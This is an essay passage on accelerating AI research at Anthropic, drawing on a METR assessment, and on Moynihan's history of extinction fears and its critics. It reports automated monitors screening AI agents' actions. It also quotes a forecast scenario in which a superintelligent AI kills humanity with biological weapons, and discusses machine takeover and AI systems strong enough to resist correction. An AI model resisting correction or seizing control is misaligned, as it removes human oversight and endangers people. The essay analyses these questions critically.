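The rise is striking, even though Anthropic used its own model to grade the work. But the share of work that AI leads doesn't measure the speed of progress, because AI could lead most tasks without speeding up progress much if the remaining human work is the slow part.

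Staff from the evaluation group METR spent eleven weeks at Anthropic and reviewed internal data for the *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). They concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

The main measure was an index of benchmark scores, which METR estimated had been rising 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that other analyses of the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. The figure was 1.4 when models from every developer were included. METR said this figure may be lower because Anthropic's earlier scores understated its progress, or because Anthropic tunes its models less to benchmarks than its rivals do.

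Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR was confident that faster growth in computing power did not explain the change. METR tentatively estimated that AI assistance accounted for about 80 percent of the current acceleration. Outsiders cannot check that estimate because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it could help competitors. Much of the remaining evidence comes from tasks with clear answers, and progress on open-ended research may be slower.

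In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Ajeya Cotra (2026), who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment, calculates what a doubling would imply. AI models improve because developers use more computing power and find better algorithms. If computing power grows no faster than before, algorithms have to improve perhaps two to three times as fast to double the overall pace. Finding better algorithms takes research labour and computing power for experiments. Cotra assumes the two matter equally, so the pace of discovery is proportional to √(labour × experimental computing power). With the same experimental computing power, a pace two to three times as fast therefore needs four to nine times the labour.

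Cotra raises this to about ten times, because researchers find the easy ideas first and each new one takes more work. Anthropic staff informally report a speed-up of about twelve times. Cotra's figure is very sensitive to the starting estimate. If algorithms were improving only 1.4 times as fast, the same formula would give only about twice the labour.

Cotra says that a naive extrapolation, in which the acceleration compounds, leads to superintelligence within a year. But she points out that help from AI has to keep growing just to maintain the new pace, since ideas keep getting harder to find. Good left open whether AI assistance would grow faster than the difficulty of the research. If it does, each round of improvement takes less time than the last, as in the four-year example, but if the two grow at the same rate, progress stays fast without speeding up further. One doubling in one year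 is too little evidence to tell which is happening. METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent more acceleration over the next year, but Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks too.

Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for this kind of progress. The company meets it if it sees capabilities advancing, or expects them to advance, at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research, and if AI is a plausible cause. In a securities filing in early November, Anthropic said it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Based on METR's assessment, Cotra thought the company had already crossed it.

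Good's proviso about docility has also become a practical matter. Anthropic said in September that about 30,000 AI agents were working on its main research platform at any one time, and that an automated system screened every action before the agents carried it out. In August the system blocked about one action in 47,000. According to IT之家, a second system flags about 100,000 transcripts a week for further checks, and about 50 of those go to a human reviewer. These figures don't measure how much the monitors missed.

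## Does fear of AI continue reason's discovery of what it can destroy?

In the introduction to his book, published as Urbanomic's *X-Risk, 7–12*, Moynihan connects debates about superintelligent AI to the "centuries-long globe-spanning drama that made them possible". This is a modest claim about the debates' origin. People needed the idea that humanity could end before they could worry that AI would end it, but the same is true of every fear of extinction, including unfounded ones.

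The continuity claim, which is bolder, is that fear of AI continues a process, begun in the Enlightenment, by which people learned what reason can destroy. Moynihan does not argue for this step by step, but most of the steps appear in interviews and in *Planetary Sapience & Planetary Stupidity*, a 2024 talk he gave to Antikythera, a think tank on the philosophy of technology.

### The claim in four premises

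1. Value depends on what humans do. These are nearly Moynihan's words. He said on the FUTURES Podcast that everything people care about "rests entirely on our own activity".
2. Understanding nature brings power over it. Moynihan says this too. In the talk he calls intelligence "a formidable physical force", and remarks that working out nature's laws led to hurricane forecasts and also to hydrogen bombs.
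3. That power creates new dangers. In Moynihan's words, the effort to predict nature and manage its risks "itself generates its own novel forms of risk".
4. Recognising and correcting such errors is the work of reason. This is partly an inference. Moynihan says that wisdom "is only ever forged from previous error", and he defines value as the ability to correct ourselves, but he does not put the two together in this way.

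If AI is a product of human understanding that could destroy what people value, then fearing it is another case of people using reason to recognise the dangers that reason creates. This conclusion is also an inference, because the talk is about climate and machines come up only in its discussion of fiction by Britton, Pawlowski and Gurk.

The premise about value needs qualifying, because Moynihan also thinks that other species, and perhaps complexity itself, are valuable whether or not anyone notices. He calls humans the only known evaluators, meaning the only beings known to be able to judge that something is good. On this view, human extinction would end such judgments, but some valuable things might survive.

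Moynihan's history supports the middle two premises well. In 1799 the German philosopher Johann Fichte predicted that scientists would learn to foresee every disaster and rid the world of hurricanes, earthquakes, volcanoes and plagues. It did not occur to him that the same knowledge might produce new disasters. In 1927 the American engineer William Abbott, who understood that burning coal warms the planet, toured the United States urging nations to set fire to their underground coal seams and let them burn day and night. He expected the warmer climate to bring elephants back to North America as garden pests.

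The premise about correction is the weakest, because somebody has to survive an error to correct it. Moynihan ends the talk hopefully, saying that people corrected such colossal errors in the past and may be able to do so again. But Abbott and the other planners he describes made their errors in plans that nobody carried out, and Moynihan himself says we should be thankful that people did not take them more seriously.

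His best example of learning in time is Venus. For decades popular magazines pictured it as a younger Earth, with jungles and perhaps dinosaurs. NASA's Mariner 2 probe flew past in December 1962 and found a scorching desert, and a Soviet probe confirmed this in 1967. The planetary scientist Andrew Ingersoll then modelled how a planet could become so hot when heat evaporates water and the vapour traps more heat, which evaporates more water. From about 1970, scientists including Carl Sagan asked whether burning enough coal and oil could do the same to Earth. Later studies suggest that it probably could not, but the question led researchers to consider the worst effects climate change could have.

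People thus learned about a fatal process from a planet where nobody lived, but they have no such example of a superintelligence. They can study and correct the faults of weaker AI systems, but a system strong enough to resist correction may have faults that the weaker ones never showed.

### Apocalypse again

Religion scholars offer another account of where ideas about AI come from. Geraci and Robinson (2019), in *Introduction to the Symposium on Artificial Intelligence and Apocalypticism*, describe a movement they call Apocalyptic AI, which grew mainly out of popular books by the roboticist Hans Moravec and the inventor Ray Kurzweil. Its followers divide the world into mind and body, or software and hardware. They feel trapped in bodies that learn slowly and die, and look forward to a world of pure computation that AIs will share with people who have uploaded their minds.

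Geraci finds the same structure, with events in the same order, in Jewish and Christian texts such as Revelation. In Revelation, Jesus reigns on Earth for a thousand years before it is finally destroyed and a New Jerusalem is created. In the modern version, technology brings a paradise on Earth before machines overthrow biological life. Geraci and Robinson list Good's intelligence explosion among the early ideas behind the movement.

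But they mostly describe a hope. Moynihan's distinction between apocalypse and extinction is a good answer to the charge that the fear is religious too, because there would be no judgment or salvation if a machine killed everyone as a side effect of its work.

One ending of the forecast *AI 2027*, published in April 2025, only partly resembles a religious apocalypse. A superintelligent AI brings cures for most diseases and an end to poverty, then finds people an impediment and kills them with biological weapons. Steven Pinker (2026) quotes this ending in *Will We All Go Together When We Go?* to criticise it. Paradise and destruction come in the order Geraci describes, but no New Jerusalem follows for humanity. Ruby Thelot (2026), in *The AI Apocalypse*, writes that in stories about AI, as in scripture, a period of upheaval is the necessary path to a new Eden. In this ending, the Eden comes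 before the upheaval.

The objection also applies to the AI utopias. Moravec expects a "Mind Fire" to sweep across the universe, and Kurzweil describes the universe "waking up". Both treat the end of biological humanity as the point of their story, so that end is an apocalypse by Moynihan's own definition.

The hope and the fear are also closely related. In 1998 Eliezer Yudkowsky, now one of the best-known people warning about AI, wrote, "My first allegiance is to the Singularity, not humanity". The Singularity is the moment when technology starts changing too fast for people to follow. According to the magazine Arc, he founded an institute in 2000 to help bring it about and later decided that AI could destroy humanity. He still expected something like the Singularity, but now he feared it. This shows that the fear has partly religious origins, though a belief with such origins can still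 be true.

Moynihan suggested a better test on the FUTURES Podcast, where he contrasted prophecy with prediction. People who make predictions try to notice when they are wrong, he said, while most prophecies are visions of what someone wants to happen. *AI 2027* named 2027 as the single most likely year, though its forecasters' median estimates were somewhat later. In late November 2026, Pinker pointed out that 2027 was about six weeks away. People who give dates can be proved wrong, and how they respond will show whether they were making a prediction or a prophecy.

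Moynihan himself hopes for something close to redemption. He said on the podcast that a good enough future could make all of history, even the billions of years before life, look less cruel and pointless. But he added that the crimes of the past will remain unforgivable, and that a good future will come only if people make it.

### Eugenics and elite panics

Tyler Harper complains in the Los Angeles Review of Books that the word "eugenics" appears nowhere in *X-Risk*. Many who wrote about extinction between the wars were eugenicists. In 1928 the doctor Charles Bond compared the poor to cancer cells and said that "we ought to welcome the extinction of the degenerate race". The biologist Julian Huxley warned in 1936 that humanity would gradually destroy itself unless it adopted eugenics widely. Harper also finds eugenics throughout the novels of Olaf Stapledon, whom Moynihan admires.

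Harper calls the aims of existential risk researchers laudable and agrees that the threats are grave, so he is not quite one of the historians Moynihan was writing against, who use the past to discredit present values. He objects that Moynihan wrote a history of progress and left out the part that reflects badly on it.

That is a fair criticism, and it damages the premise about correcting errors. The eugenicists believed they had recognised a danger to the species and were correcting it, but the correction was the real danger. Moynihan knows this can happen. On the podcast he condemned people in the 1950s and 1960s who were so worried about overpopulation that they wanted sterilisation programmes in poor countries, and he conceded that Kant's and Hegel's universal human being had really meant only some humans. But he blames the sterilisation plans on a pessimistic tradition he opposes, whereas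 Harper finds eugenics among the optimists who wanted to improve humanity. Harper also quotes Moynihan's statement that the way to the future "is the path of bioenhancement".

Harper (2024), in *The 100-Year Extinction Panic Is Back, Right on Schedule*, describes fear of extinction as coming in bursts. Politicians, scientists and executives start these panics when rapid change threatens their position, and the panics die down as people get used to the change. The panic of the 1920s included a fear of machines. When the play *R.U.R.* opened in Tokyo in 1923, its murderous robots so alarmed the biology professor Makoto Nishimura that he set out to build benevolent ones to protect humanity from them. Harper adds that predictions that machines would replace people failed in the 1920s, the 1960s and the 1980s.

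The bursts of fear fit poorly with the continuity claim. If people had been steadily learning what their machines could destroy, the fear should have grown with the machines instead of flaring up and fading. A fear can fade because people have checked it and found it baseless, or because they have lost interest, and only the first involves reason. Harper does not say which happened, but he does not think today's fears are baseless, since he wants governments to treat AI and other existential risks as urgent.

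The science writer Philip Ball reads the same history in the opposite way to Moynihan, who sees it as a gradual discovery. In *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, an October 2026 article for Prospect, Ball sees a stock of stories about intelligent machines that has made the public easy to frighten. He argues that the AI industry has exploited these stories to set the terms of the debate, and that the warnings flatter the people who make the technology.

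Ball may be right about why the warnings spread, but that does not settle whether they are true. Industrialists have also had reasons to deny danger. Moynihan's talk describes the Belgian chemist Corneille-Jean Koene, who held patents and had money in Belgian industry. In 1856 Koene told an audience that factory smoke disinfected the air and that cities needed more of it. He mocked people who complained, and the audience applauded.

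### Torres's existential moods

Torres tells much of the same history as a series of "existential moods". A mood is the general feeling that results when most people share the same assumptions about whether humanity can go extinct, how likely that is, whether it could happen soon, what could cause it, and whether people might invent new causes.

Moynihan and Torres agree that the idea of human extinction is recent, but they disagree about when it arrived and why. Moynihan credits the science and moral philosophy of the Enlightenment. Torres puts the main change in the nineteenth century, when Christianity began to decline and people no longer assumed that their souls, and therefore humanity, were immortal. They disagree partly because Moynihan looks for the first people to have the idea, such as d'Holbach in the 1770s, while Torres looks for when it became widespread.

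Torres and Moynihan also disagree about the role of ethics. Torres's list of questions does not include how bad extinction would be, while Moynihan thinks people came to see extinction as possible because they realised how bad it would be. For Torres, then, a new mood need not mean that anyone has become wiser, since the answers to those questions might change because of a discovery or a decade of bad events.

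One of Torres's main examples does not fit the continuity claim. In the early 1850s, physicists formulated the second law of thermodynamics and concluded that Earth would one day become uninhabitable. Gloom about this lasted for decades, and in 1903 Bertrand Russell was still lamenting that all human achievement would end up under the debris of a ruined universe. This danger came from nature rather than human reason, and no human could correct it. So the fear of extinction has more than one source, and AI continues only the part of the history that concerns dangers humans create, such as the bomb.

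### Failed alarms and false comfort

The political scientist John Mueller (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the persistent survival of cosmic alarmism*, thinks warnings about AI repeat earlier predictions of catastrophe. After the First World War, a British prime minister predicted that the next one would wipe out European civilisation. In 1979 the political scientist Hans Morgenthau wrote that the world was heading for a nuclear war and that nothing could prevent it. Since then, Mueller writes, alarmists have moved on to Japan, China and terrorism, and now to AI.

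Mueller also jokes that if everyone is still here in ten years, the people who gave AI a 10 percent chance of wiping out humanity within a decade can announce that they were 90 percent right.

This record is evidence against forecasters who were certain, as Morgenthau was. It is weaker evidence against moderate estimates of risk. If, for illustration, nuclear weapons had carried a 1 percent chance of extinction in each of the past eighty years, the chance of surviving all eighty would be 0.99⁸⁰, or about 45 percent, so survival would be no surprise. With a 10 percent risk each year, the chance would be about one in 4,600, and survival would be strong evidence that the estimate was too high. Neither result would apply to a new technology with different dangers. A list like Mueller's also can never include a correct prediction of human extinction, because nobody would be left to add it.

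Some predicted disasters may also fail to happen because people act on the warnings. Harper notes that governments signed the Geneva Protocol against chemical and biological weapons in 1925, less than a year after Churchill warned that such weapons could help exterminate humanity. It is hard to prove that warnings like his made the difference. But Mueller himself agrees with a New York Times editorial that society can restrain a dangerous innovation once it decides to, and people are unlikely to decide to do so if nobody has mentioned the danger.

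Moynihan's talk includes a similar argument from the past, on a far larger scale. In the early 1900s geologists found signs of ancient ice ages, which did not fit the belief that Earth had only cooled since it formed. The planet seemed older and better at regulating itself than anyone had thought. Many scientists concluded that life, having lasted so long, would last as long again. The sociologist Lester Ward had already made an estimate in 1907. He believed that Mars was 96 million years old and still had a civilisation, and that Earth was 72 million years old, so he concluded that thinking life on Earth would last at least another 24 million years.

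The mineralogist Vladimir Vernadsky and the Jesuit palaeontologist Pierre Teilhard de Chardin applied the same reasoning to the noosphere. In 1935 Teilhard listed microbes, sterility and war among the ways humanity might end, and wrote that "we have nothing to fear from them". He was sure that evolution had come too far to stop. According to Nonzero's *Artificial Intelligence and the Noosphere*, he also welcomed machines, because information technology would link people into a "brain of brains". Vernadsky had asked in the 1920s whether people would use atomic energy for good or for self-destruction. By 1944, with the war still going on, he had decided that science could not lead to self-destruction, because science was a product of the planet's long development.

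Mueller's argument is better than theirs because it relies on what people have done in dangerous situations rather than on destiny. But all three expect a new danger to turn out like past ones, and no past technology was like a superintelligence. On the podcast, Moynihan criticised the same reasoning about COVID-19, which relied on humanity having come through earlier pandemics.

However, refuting Vernadsky's argument for safety does not show that AI is dangerous, and the risk remains as uncertain as before. His prediction that humanity would not destroy itself has held so far, even though his reasoning was poor.

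### What a machine takeover would destroy

The continuity claim is about reason destroying what people value. Whether AI could do that depends on what would be left afterwards.

Pawlowski's unconscious Leviathan is the clearest case. While people live on as its cells, any reasoning they still do no longer controls what happens. If the organism then dispensed with them, humanity and reason would both be gone, which would be extinction in Moynihan's full sense. Even the machines might not last, as in Gurk's *Tuzub-37*, which ends with its machines, driven mad by the poisoned air, destroying one another.

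This case also exposes a gap in Moynihan's account of value. If value is just the ability to correct oneself, an unconscious system that detected and fixed its own faults would have value. Yet in his Noema essay, Moynihan calls Pawlowski's creature "blind" and "joyless", which suggests he thinks experience matters too.

A machine successor that could reason would be harder to classify. Torres distinguishes terminal extinction, in which humans disappear forever, from final extinction, in which they also leave no worthy successors. If intelligent machines replaced humanity and were worthy successors, the extinction would be terminal but not final. The continuity claim gives no grounds for objecting to this outcome, because reason would survive, having destroyed only the species that first had it.

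The host of the FUTURES Podcast asked Moynihan whether people should be willing to get out of AI's way if it could preserve intelligence better than they can. Moynihan did not say yes, but he answered that a narrow attachment to the human is often an attachment to what humans happen to be rather than what they could become, and that people might one day find loyalty to their home planet as irrational as loyalty to a bloodline. He said that whether intelligence can exist without a body is a different question. Earlier, while discussing intelligent life elsewhere in the universe, he called humans "the bootloader for what is valuable and intelligent", after the small program that starts a computer's main software and then hands over to it. He was not talking about AI, and it would be unfair to read the remark as support for replacing people, though nothing in his definition of value rules out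 replacing them.

Whether a machine could be a worthy successor to humanity depends largely on what it means to correct oneself. Minsky's imagined machine could correct every mistake in its work on the Riemann hypothesis without ever asking whether the project was worth the deaths. Moynihan has more than this in mind, since he describes people looking at a world full of suffering and working out how to reach a better one. By that standard, Minsky's machine would not be a worthy successor, however clever it was, though a machine that questioned its own goals might be. Even then, killing everyone to make room for it would be a terrible wrong to the people killed, and we can see that without Moynihan's argument about value.

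The tame humans in Butler's letter have lost the least. They are alive and can still think, so neither humanity nor reason has disappeared, but they have lost control. Moynihan could object to this on grounds from a different part of his thought. He agrees with Kant that mere survival is not enough, and believes people have a vocation to revise and improve what they are. Humans kept in comfort by machines might still change their own habits, but they could not change the direction of their civilisation.

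Bostrom's definition of existential risk covers that loss only if it is permanent. People who could still take back control from the machines would have lost far less than people who could not, even if both groups lived equally well.
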